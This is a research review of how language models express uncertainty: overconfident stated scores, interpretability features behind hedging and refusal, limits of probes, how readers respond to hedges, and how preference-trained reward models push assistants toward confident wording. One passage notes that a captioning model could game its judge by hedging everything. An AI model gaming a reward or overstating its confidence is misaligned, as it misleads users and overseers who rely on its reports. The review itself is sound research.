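How overconfident a model appears depends heavily on how it is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. It could still be in either of the other two, so the model should answer that it "might" be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should answer that it "is" in the blue box.

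They tested 300 uncertain and 150 certain stories in three formats. The model could express uncertainty through its choice of words, by answering "I don't know", or by giving a score below 5 on a 1-to-5 scale. It nearly always expressed certainty when the story justified it. The table gives the share of uncertain stories on which it wrongly expressed certainty, and the number of errors that a later intervention corrected.

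| Format | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Number | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The 80% may overstate the problem. For the numerical prompt, the model had to rate its confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question", but it had not given an answer. It could reasonably report a 5 to mean it was certain that the story leaves the matter open. The abstention prompt included explicit instructions on when to answer "I don't know", so the formats also differed in how clear their instructions were.

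The researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation as a large set of features. Only a few of these features are active at once. The researchers identified 20 that were more active in uncertain stories and also pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing these features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on the certain stories, where the model's score stayed at 100%.

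Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model answers confidently by default, unless a small group of features is active enough to override that default. Tripling the activity of the 20 features produced the corrections in the table. The same features affected wording and abstention but almost never changed the stated score, because the model already assigned an average probability of 95% to a score of 5 in the cases it got wrong. A change that corrects hedging may therefore fail to correct stated scores. The evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

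Stated numbers also did badly in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tested whether models could name a target word. The rating from 0 to 100 that a model gave before trying predicted success no better than chance. Signals from the model's hidden states, token probabilities and repeated answers all did better than chance.

The uncertainty a model expresses in words can also correspond to a single direction in its hidden states. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had another language model score how much doubt each answer expressed, then subtracted the average hidden state for the most assertive answers from the average for the most doubtful. Adding the resulting direction made the answers more doubtful, and removing it made them more assertive. Directions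 from different question sets were similar.

Ji and colleagues found that the doubt models expressed only loosely matched their internal uncertainty, measured by how much a model's answers varied in meaning when it was asked the same question repeatedly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions but only 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Steering the models' wording to match their internal uncertainty reduced confident false answers by about 30% on average.

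Much of that improvement came from refusals. Llama's confident false answers fell from 32.4% of responses to 22.3%. Of the 10.1-point drop, 6.7 points came from giving fewer false answers and 3.4 from expressing doubt in the false answers it still gave. Its refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and its correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Because the measure of doubt counts "I don't know" as well as "maybe", the direction may partly control whether the model answers at all.

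### Familiar names and the decision to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant, decides whether to answer a question. The researchers gave the model a name it doesn't recognise, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

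The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the assistant declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate these features further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical".

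The same mechanism can produce a confident error. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people and answers, which suppressed the features for declining even though the model didn't know the answer. When the researchers inhibited the features for known people and answers strongly enough, the model refused.

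Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions for known and unknown entities that could make a model refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. The later work on Claude adds an account of how such features interact, but it is incomplete because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

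Claude's default here is the opposite of Qwen3-4B's, which is to express certainty unless something overrides it. The models' post-training differs, and so do the tasks, one of which involves recalling a fact and the other drawing a conclusion from a story. Assistants may not all share a single default. In both cases, though, a separate mechanism controls whether the assistant expresses doubt, and that mechanism can respond to the wrong thing.

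### A signal without the words to report it

Base training can produce an internal signal that never appears in the text a model writes. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They measured its perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder for the model to predict, on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for the invented events as for the real ones, and 4.24 times as high when a real event had an invented detail added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

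The model's words didn't reflect this difference. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3% of responses to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, officials often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model had copied this convention. As training continued, the perplexity gap grew, but the rate of hedging showed no upward trend. The difference in hedging is only suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run.

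Chen and colleagues compared eight models in three languages. Six had higher perplexity on invented history, but none learned to express uncertainty when warranted. The researchers conclude that this ability requires explicit training signals such as RLHF. Their results support the narrower claim that models don't learn to express uncertainty from text where hedging is largely unrelated to ignorance. The models are very small by current standards, and perplexity measures how familiar a text is rather than confidence in an answer.

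### What the probes may be reading

Steering provides direct evidence that particular directions control what a model reports. The evidence for an internal signal of correctness is weaker, because much of it comes from probes, and a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as the question's difficulty. Miao and Ungar's probe made its estimate before the model had answered, so it could not have detected an error in a particular answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that receives only features of the question, such as its subject, length and keywords, and notes that most probing studies omit this check.

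If a model had private information about its own errors, its hidden states should predict those errors better than another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage on standard tests, possibly because models tend to get the same questions right. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the average failure rate of five other models on a question predicted a model's failure better than any probe of that model's own hidden states.

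Hidden states may also add little to the information in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined the two sources for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. On a second task, where the output alone already gave a nearly perfect AUROC, the gain was 0.004 or less.

These results undermine the claim that a model has internal information about when it is wrong, but they matter less for calibration. A stated confidence based only on how hard a question is for models in general would still be far more useful than one that is always 90%.

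A more serious problem is that a probe can track something other than the truth. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. The estimate seemed to track the answer the model settled on, whether right or wrong. This pattern found some support in Llama 3 8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

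Probes can also fail on new kinds of task. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for truthfulness generalised only between tasks that need similar skills. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) identified a kind of false answer whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, so standard detectors miss it. The paper argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. The Karpathy error fits that description, since the model had relevant knowledge and drew the wrong answer from it.

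Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether accuracy and stated confidence remain separate in larger models. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's informative ratings give some reason to doubt that the two are as separate in larger models. However, Gemma rated answers it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated questions before answering them.

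## What hedging words convey

Hedging words help users only if the model uses them for the claims it is less sure of and readers then trust those claims less. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in separate studies.

### What a hedge means to the model

Scores for faithful calibration usually depend on how human readers interpret a hedge, so they may underrate a model that uses hedges differently but consistently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" for claims it was 90% sure of, a user who learned this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan tested whether models' hedges have stable meanings like this.

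Marker internal confidence is the average internal confidence of the sentences in one dataset that contain a given hedge. Internal confidence is estimated from the agreement among repeated answers. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its marker internal confidence is 0.7. The absence of a hedge also counts as a marker, with its own value.

One study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt asked for at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain. The study used each hedge's confidence value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing the same hedge. Within a dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When the value came from a different dataset, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

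The internal confidence behind a hedge varies between datasets, partly because some have harder questions. In several models, the confidence that accompanied a given hedge on a dataset correlated with the model's accuracy on that dataset at above 0.6. The same "I think" therefore tends to go with lower internal confidence on hard questions than on easy ones, and a user who doesn't know how hard a question is can't correct for that.

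The hedges' values were also close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was only 8% to 29% of their mean. At 20%, for example, hedges with a mean value of 0.75 would have a standard deviation of 0.15. Liu and Cohan argue that the models were not equally sure of everything, because confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, since one sentence at each extreme is enough to produce the full range. Whatever the cause, the choice of one hedge over another conveyed little about the model's confidence.

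Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, as the results for five of the models show when unhedged sentences are excluded.

| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
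| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Larger models generally used hedges more consistently but distinguished less between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of the 13 models, but its hedges had nearly identical values, which makes them easy to predict. Telling four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty further narrowed the spread between their hedges' values in every case. Earlier work had found that such prompts make wording more faithful when judged by how humans interpret hedges, so an improvement for readers doesn't necessarily mean that the model distinguishes more finely between hedges.

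### Hedges in ordinary answers

Unlike most users' prompts, Liu and Cohan's invited hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of answers from five open-weight models told only to answer accurately and concisely. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any response.

Researchers asked models 142 factual questions in a clear form and in an underspecified form that left out the main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the underspecified questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the clear versions.

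The models' wording was a weak signal of error. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers with no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Treating a hedge as a yes-or-no signal of error gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using three grades of certainty.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so a hedge did carry information. But only about one answer in six had a hedge. The models also hedged wrong answers to underspecified questions about as often as wrong answers to clear ones (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). They stated an assumption or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to underspecified questions.

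The 75.3% figure depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. The coding graded "likely" and "generally" the same as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained words that most people would call hedges. The two raters also agreed only moderately on the wording at first. They agreed perfectly after they reread the definitions and rescored the wording, which is weak evidence that other people would code the answers the same way.

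The researchers also relabelled 247 replies after the raters had finished. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the registered rules counted them as abstentions. An AI assistant helped with the review, and the published data include the original labels. The correction seems right, but it shows that two raters can agree closely while making the same mistake. The paper lists nine deviations from the registration. For example, the researchers collected the responses again after finding errors in the prompts, and each rater scored about half of the responses instead of all of them.

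The study also dropped a planned test that involved asking the models the same question repeatedly. Without that test, it can't show whether the models were internally unsure of the wrong answers they stated plainly. The results show that unprompted hedges are a poor guide to accuracy, but not that they misrepresent the models' internal confidence.

Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain makes its wording a somewhat better guide to whether its answers are correct. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared prompts that included this instruction with plain questions. For gpt-oss-120b, which Sadi and colleagues also tested, the instruction raised the AUROC of the model's wording from 0.47 to 0.56 on a set of hard factual questions and from 0.63 to 0.68 on an easier set. GPT-5 mini improved from 0.76 to 0.81 on the hard set.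 These scores treat a refusal as zero confidence, so they partly measure how well a model chooses which questions to decline.

### Words for known probabilities

A model may hedge badly because it misjudges its confidence or because it chooses the wrong words to express it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the choice of words by giving nine models the numbers to describe.

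Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the estimates, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The score, out of 1, measured how often stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for phrases the model never used.

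GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood. Its phrases were also close to the probability ranges experts assign to them, with an average error of 0.08, while the other models' errors were mostly between 0.24 and 0.41. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how widely the estimates varied. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it received the same input, so its low score did not come from random variation.

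Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the models the two parameters behind each set of estimates, but this did not improve any model's score. They conclude that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words.

However, the low uncertainty scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers drew the estimates from beta distributions, which here were bell-like curves between 0 and 1, and even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 0.07. A model that never called estimates so close together "completely uncertain" was arguably right, but it lost points under the logarithmic penalty for using fewer phrases. A model that used three of the seven phrases in perfect order would score log 3 / log 7, or about 0.56.

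The main score also measured uncertainty by a parameter that doesn't correspond exactly to the spread of the estimates. Using the variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's to 0.54, which narrows the gap between the two tasks but doesn't close it. GPT-5.4's likelihood results show that a model can match words to probabilities well when it is given the probabilities, so its poor use of hedges elsewhere would need another explanation.

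### How readers respond

Hedges can change what readers accept, for better or worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person who could not see the board described a piece, and GPT-4.1 chose and placed one. 210 participants took that person's position and judged whether to accept each move. Only about 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one version of the task.

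| What participants received | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| A precise description of the piece as well | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The description, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

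Participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones with the original messages. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. On the wrong moves that had a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which a real assistant could not do.

In one version, Poelitz and colleagues based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty. They asked the model for a probability for each available piece and added a hedge when those probabilities were spread widely. Of the moves this rule flagged, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all moves. Acceptance of the correct moves it flagged fell from 87% to 49%, but that comparison rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Acceptance of the wrong moves it flagged fell from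 57% to 41%, which could be chance.

The results don't suggest that readers trust an assistant's unhedged statements more when it hedges at other times. Participants rated the model's apparent confidence on unhedged wrong moves at 70 out of 100 in the version with well-placed hedges, and at 85 for the same moves in the version without hedges. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of refusals, similarly found that participants did not seem to infer greater confidence in an AI's definite answers when it sometimes declined to answer. Occasional hedges may make readers a little warier of everything an assistant tells them.

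Confidence labels had much smaller effects in a larger experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence suggesting how well sources agreed. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a five-point scale. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount.

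Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, which is unsurprising because they no longer needed an estimate. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one, and they suggest that indicators should lean towards caution. But participants who saw high confidence had started with more trust, so their trust had more room to drop. The puzzle study shows that too much caution can also do harm, because unnecessary hedges can lead people to reject correct answers.

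The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Warren and colleagues' participants rated a single answer, while those in the puzzle study judged a series of moves and chose what to do next. Neither experiment involved a live conversation in which people faced consequences for being wrong.

### Differences between languages

A hedge of the same strength can have a different effect in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions with an expression of certainty or uncertainty. The models' use of these expressions broadly matched that of human speakers. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think". Strong expressions made up 80% of those it used in Mandarin and 42% in English.

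The researchers tested whether more hedging in Japanese protects Japanese users. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because the same people did the task in both languages, differences between individuals could not explain the results.

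Participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, but they also relied more often on strongly worded ones (79% against 66%). They may therefore have been more willing to rely on any reply that expressed some certainty, not just more likely to discount hedges. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate for strongly worded replies by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the resulting risk of relying on a confident error was 7.5% in English (0.663 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149). The reliance rates came from geography questions and the error rates from a different test, so the comparison between languages is more informative than the percentages.

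The results also seem to conflict with those of Terranova and colleagues, whose Japanese readers gave lower probabilities to expressions of high certainty. But Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on it. A reader can notice that an answer sounds tentative and still not check it.

Terranova and colleagues found the largest differences between languages at the extremes of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers, for example, gave higher probabilities than others to expressions of very low certainty. Some of this may be because GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, so readers of different languages were not judging exact translations. In their tests of 23 models, calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French. Language remained associated with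 calibration after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy.

### Can a hedge have a number?

Many of these studies assign one probability to each hedge, which can hide a lot of disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 expressions. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean that reliable annotators had given for that level of confidence. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings met this criterion, and only 1,622 expressions had the three valid ratings needed for the final test set.

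Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have reflected honest differences in interpretation. Tao and colleagues trained a small model to convert hedges into numbers, and its typical error on the test set was about 7 points out of 100. The remaining readers agreed on the expressions in that test set, so the error is probably larger for hedges in general. They also used their data to fine-tune a model to hedge more reliably.

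Terranova and colleagues instead represent each hedge as a probability distribution fitted to the ranges that readers gave. This preserves the readers' disagreement, but a distribution drawn from seven to ten annotators still depends on who they were and how the researchers asked the question. Liu and Cohan found that a hedge's meaning for the model can change with the difficulty of the task, and the distribution can't capture that either.

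Replacing words with percentages doesn't fully solve the problem. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence indicators. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

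The objection matters most for studies that measure the exact gap between a hedge and a model's confidence. Suppose readers place a hedge anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61, the average range for English expressions in Terranova and colleagues' study. If the model's internal confidence is 0.9, the gap is at least 0.29 for all these readers, so the hedge clearly understates it. If the internal confidence is 0.5, the gap is at most 0.11, and differences between readers could account for all of it. AUROC only requires ranking the wording from weaker to stronger, and the puzzle study measured what people accepted without assigning hedges a number. So the evidence that models leave most errors unhedged, and that misplaced hedges can mislead readers, doesn't depend on matching each hedge to a probability.

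## Overconfidence learned from preference ratings

Assistants may learn to be overconfident because the people who rate their answers favour ones that sound sure. A reward model trained on those people's choices would score such answers highly, and an assistant trained to earn high scores would learn to sound sure. The bias could also enter when the reward model generalises from the choices, or when training pushes the assistant towards high scores.

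A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). Developers train it on pairs of answers by minimising

−log σ(*R*(*x*, *y_c*) − *R*(*x*, *y_r*))

where *y_c* is the answer the rater chose, *y_r* is the one they rejected, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The σ term is the predicted probability that a rater prefers *y_c*. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. The data record which answer won but not why, so the reward model can learn to score any feature that tends to accompany winning answers.

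### The same answer with a different number

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first proposed this explanation for stated confidence. They compared two models before and after preference training, one with PPO and the other with DPO. Each model answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

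To find out why, the researchers took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. High confidence scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. The reward models tended to rate the same answer higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, even when people had rejected the answer. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score.

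Raters probably did not teach the reward models this directly, because preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The models probably generalised from something else in the data, such as differences in wording.

Leng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in two ways. In the ordinary version, the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the same reward model scored the answer together with the stated confidence. The table shows the results on commonsense questions, with average confidence calculated as accuracy plus ECE. This calculation is exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

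| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.93 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.94 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.511 |

When the reward model could score the stated confidence, the assistant learned to rate its confidence 10 almost every time, and its ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that a reward model can teach overconfidence, because the two PPO versions shared a reward model and differed only in their prompts. The effect was much smaller in Mistral 7B, possibly because its training used a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate.

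Ordinary PPO had a much weaker effect. It lowered Llama's ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning), although the paper's summary describes it as worsening calibration. Average confidence rose by about two points at most, and accuracy usually rose by more.

### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. They had OpenAssistant's open reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, worded in 30 ways. Plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" scored 4.03 on average. Answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and answers with a weakener, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", scored −1.86.

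The reward model favoured answers with no comment on certainty, and its scores didn't follow how sure an answer sounded. In a separate experiment, people relied on strengthened answers 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and weakened ones 10%. If the reward model had scored apparent confidence, strengthened answers would have done about as well as plain ones, but they scored 3.2 points lower.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four preference datasets used to train this reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so raters did not favour emphatic wording. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, which is plausible, but raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because their content was worse.

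The raters' preference for plain texts was much milder than the reward model's. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model scored plain answers an average of 5.9 points higher than weakened ones, which corresponds to the plain answer winning more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the rated texts differed in content and the test answers were unusually short. Still, it suggests that reward modelling can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

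Raters could also reward confident wording without liking it, if they miss the errors in it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with five models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. A hidden instruction told the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the outputs, and the authors carefully checked a smaller sample. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

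| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they ranked the three styles for errors in the opposite order to the authors. They found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the authors found the most. The authors' sample was small, and they acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

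A separate group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, and these scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious may also have made the answers less useful. But raters who overlook errors in assertive text will sometimes choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one, and a reward model will learn from those choices.

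Hosking and colleagues' findings are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' counts of strengtheners, because an answer can be assertive without containing a phrase such as "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues searched for such phrases, while Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the whole response.

### Reward models in 2026

The OpenAssistant reward model is old and weak by current standards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it alongside four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They gave each model direct answers, such as "The answer is 12", and the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. The questions covered mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

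Researchers who tested five reward models argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

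The newer reward models did somewhat better with explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They checked whether each model favoured higher labels on the questions where it could identify the correct answer. The correlation was weak for the newer models, at 0.35 for the RewardBench 2 leader and between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other three, and zero for the OpenAssistant model.

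The bias against hedged wording can be at least partly removed. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's hidden states that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The reward models then favoured direct answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they could not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train assistants with the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's own hedging is unknown.

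Some developers deliberately penalise hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for training models to caption images, which allows each caption a number of hedges, such as "possibly" and "seems", without penalty, depending on the caption's length. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The aim is to stop a model from gaming the judge by hedging everything. This is sensible, but the penalty depends only on the number of hedges, so it also applies to captions that hedge because the image is hard to make out.

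### From a biased reward to an overconfident assistant

A biased reward model doesn't always make an assistant more overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the reward model that led RewardBench 2. After 600 steps, the assistant's stated confidence and accuracy were both about the same as before training.

The result changed when the researchers penalised long answers. They replaced the reward *R* with

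*R* − λ*n*/100

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and ran the training four times at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also raised stated confidence. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice ones. The paper's explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated in the reward, so when length stops paying off, training pushes harder on confidence. Part of the effect may be simpler, because hedges take up tokens. With λ at 4, a ten-token hedge costs 0.4 points.

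The runs without a penalty fit the small effect that ordinary PPO had in Leng and colleagues' experiments. A reward model can only reinforce differences that appear in the answers it scores, and few everyday prompts lead a model to state its confidence. The runs don't show that preference training is harmless, though, because the model had already been through post-training.

### Two corrections to the reward

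Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to stop PPO from rewarding high confidence regardless of quality. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers attach a high score *h* and a low score *l* to both answers in each pair, then fine-tune an existing reward model to minimise

−log σ(*R*(*y_c*, *h*) − *R*(*y_c*, *l*)) − log σ(*R*(*y_r*, *l*) − *R*(*y_r*, *h*))

The first term of the loss trains the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when it states high confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected answer higher when it states low confidence. The method doesn't need correctness labels because it uses whether an answer was chosen as a proxy for whether it is correct.

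PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and calculates

*r* = *r̂* + *w*(*r̂* − Δ)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *w* is 2 in the main experiments. If an answer scores one point above the average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward, and a stated confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. The signs reverse for an answer one point below the average.

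The formula's adjustment is linear in *s*, which makes it a weak way to teach calibration. A model maximizes its reward by stating 1 when it expects an above-average score and 0 when it expects a below-average one. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 0.7. The running average also mixes different prompts, although preference data only determine how answers to the same prompt compare, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

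Both corrections nevertheless lowered Llama's ECE on the commonsense questions, from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. The corrected models stated lower confidence, but that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The AUROC was 0.582 with ordinary PPO, 0.557 with PPO-M and 0.584 with PPO-C.

The improvement was also limited on harder tasks. When the models had to answer grade-school mathematics problems without working through them, they got only 10% to 12% right, yet both corrected versions of Llama still stated an average confidence above 0.9. Strengthening PPO-C by raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 lowered the commonsense ECE from 0.155 to 0.046, but the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult technical requests, also fell from 14.7 to 13.7. Using both corrections together gave an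 ECE of 0.177, no better than ordinary PPO.

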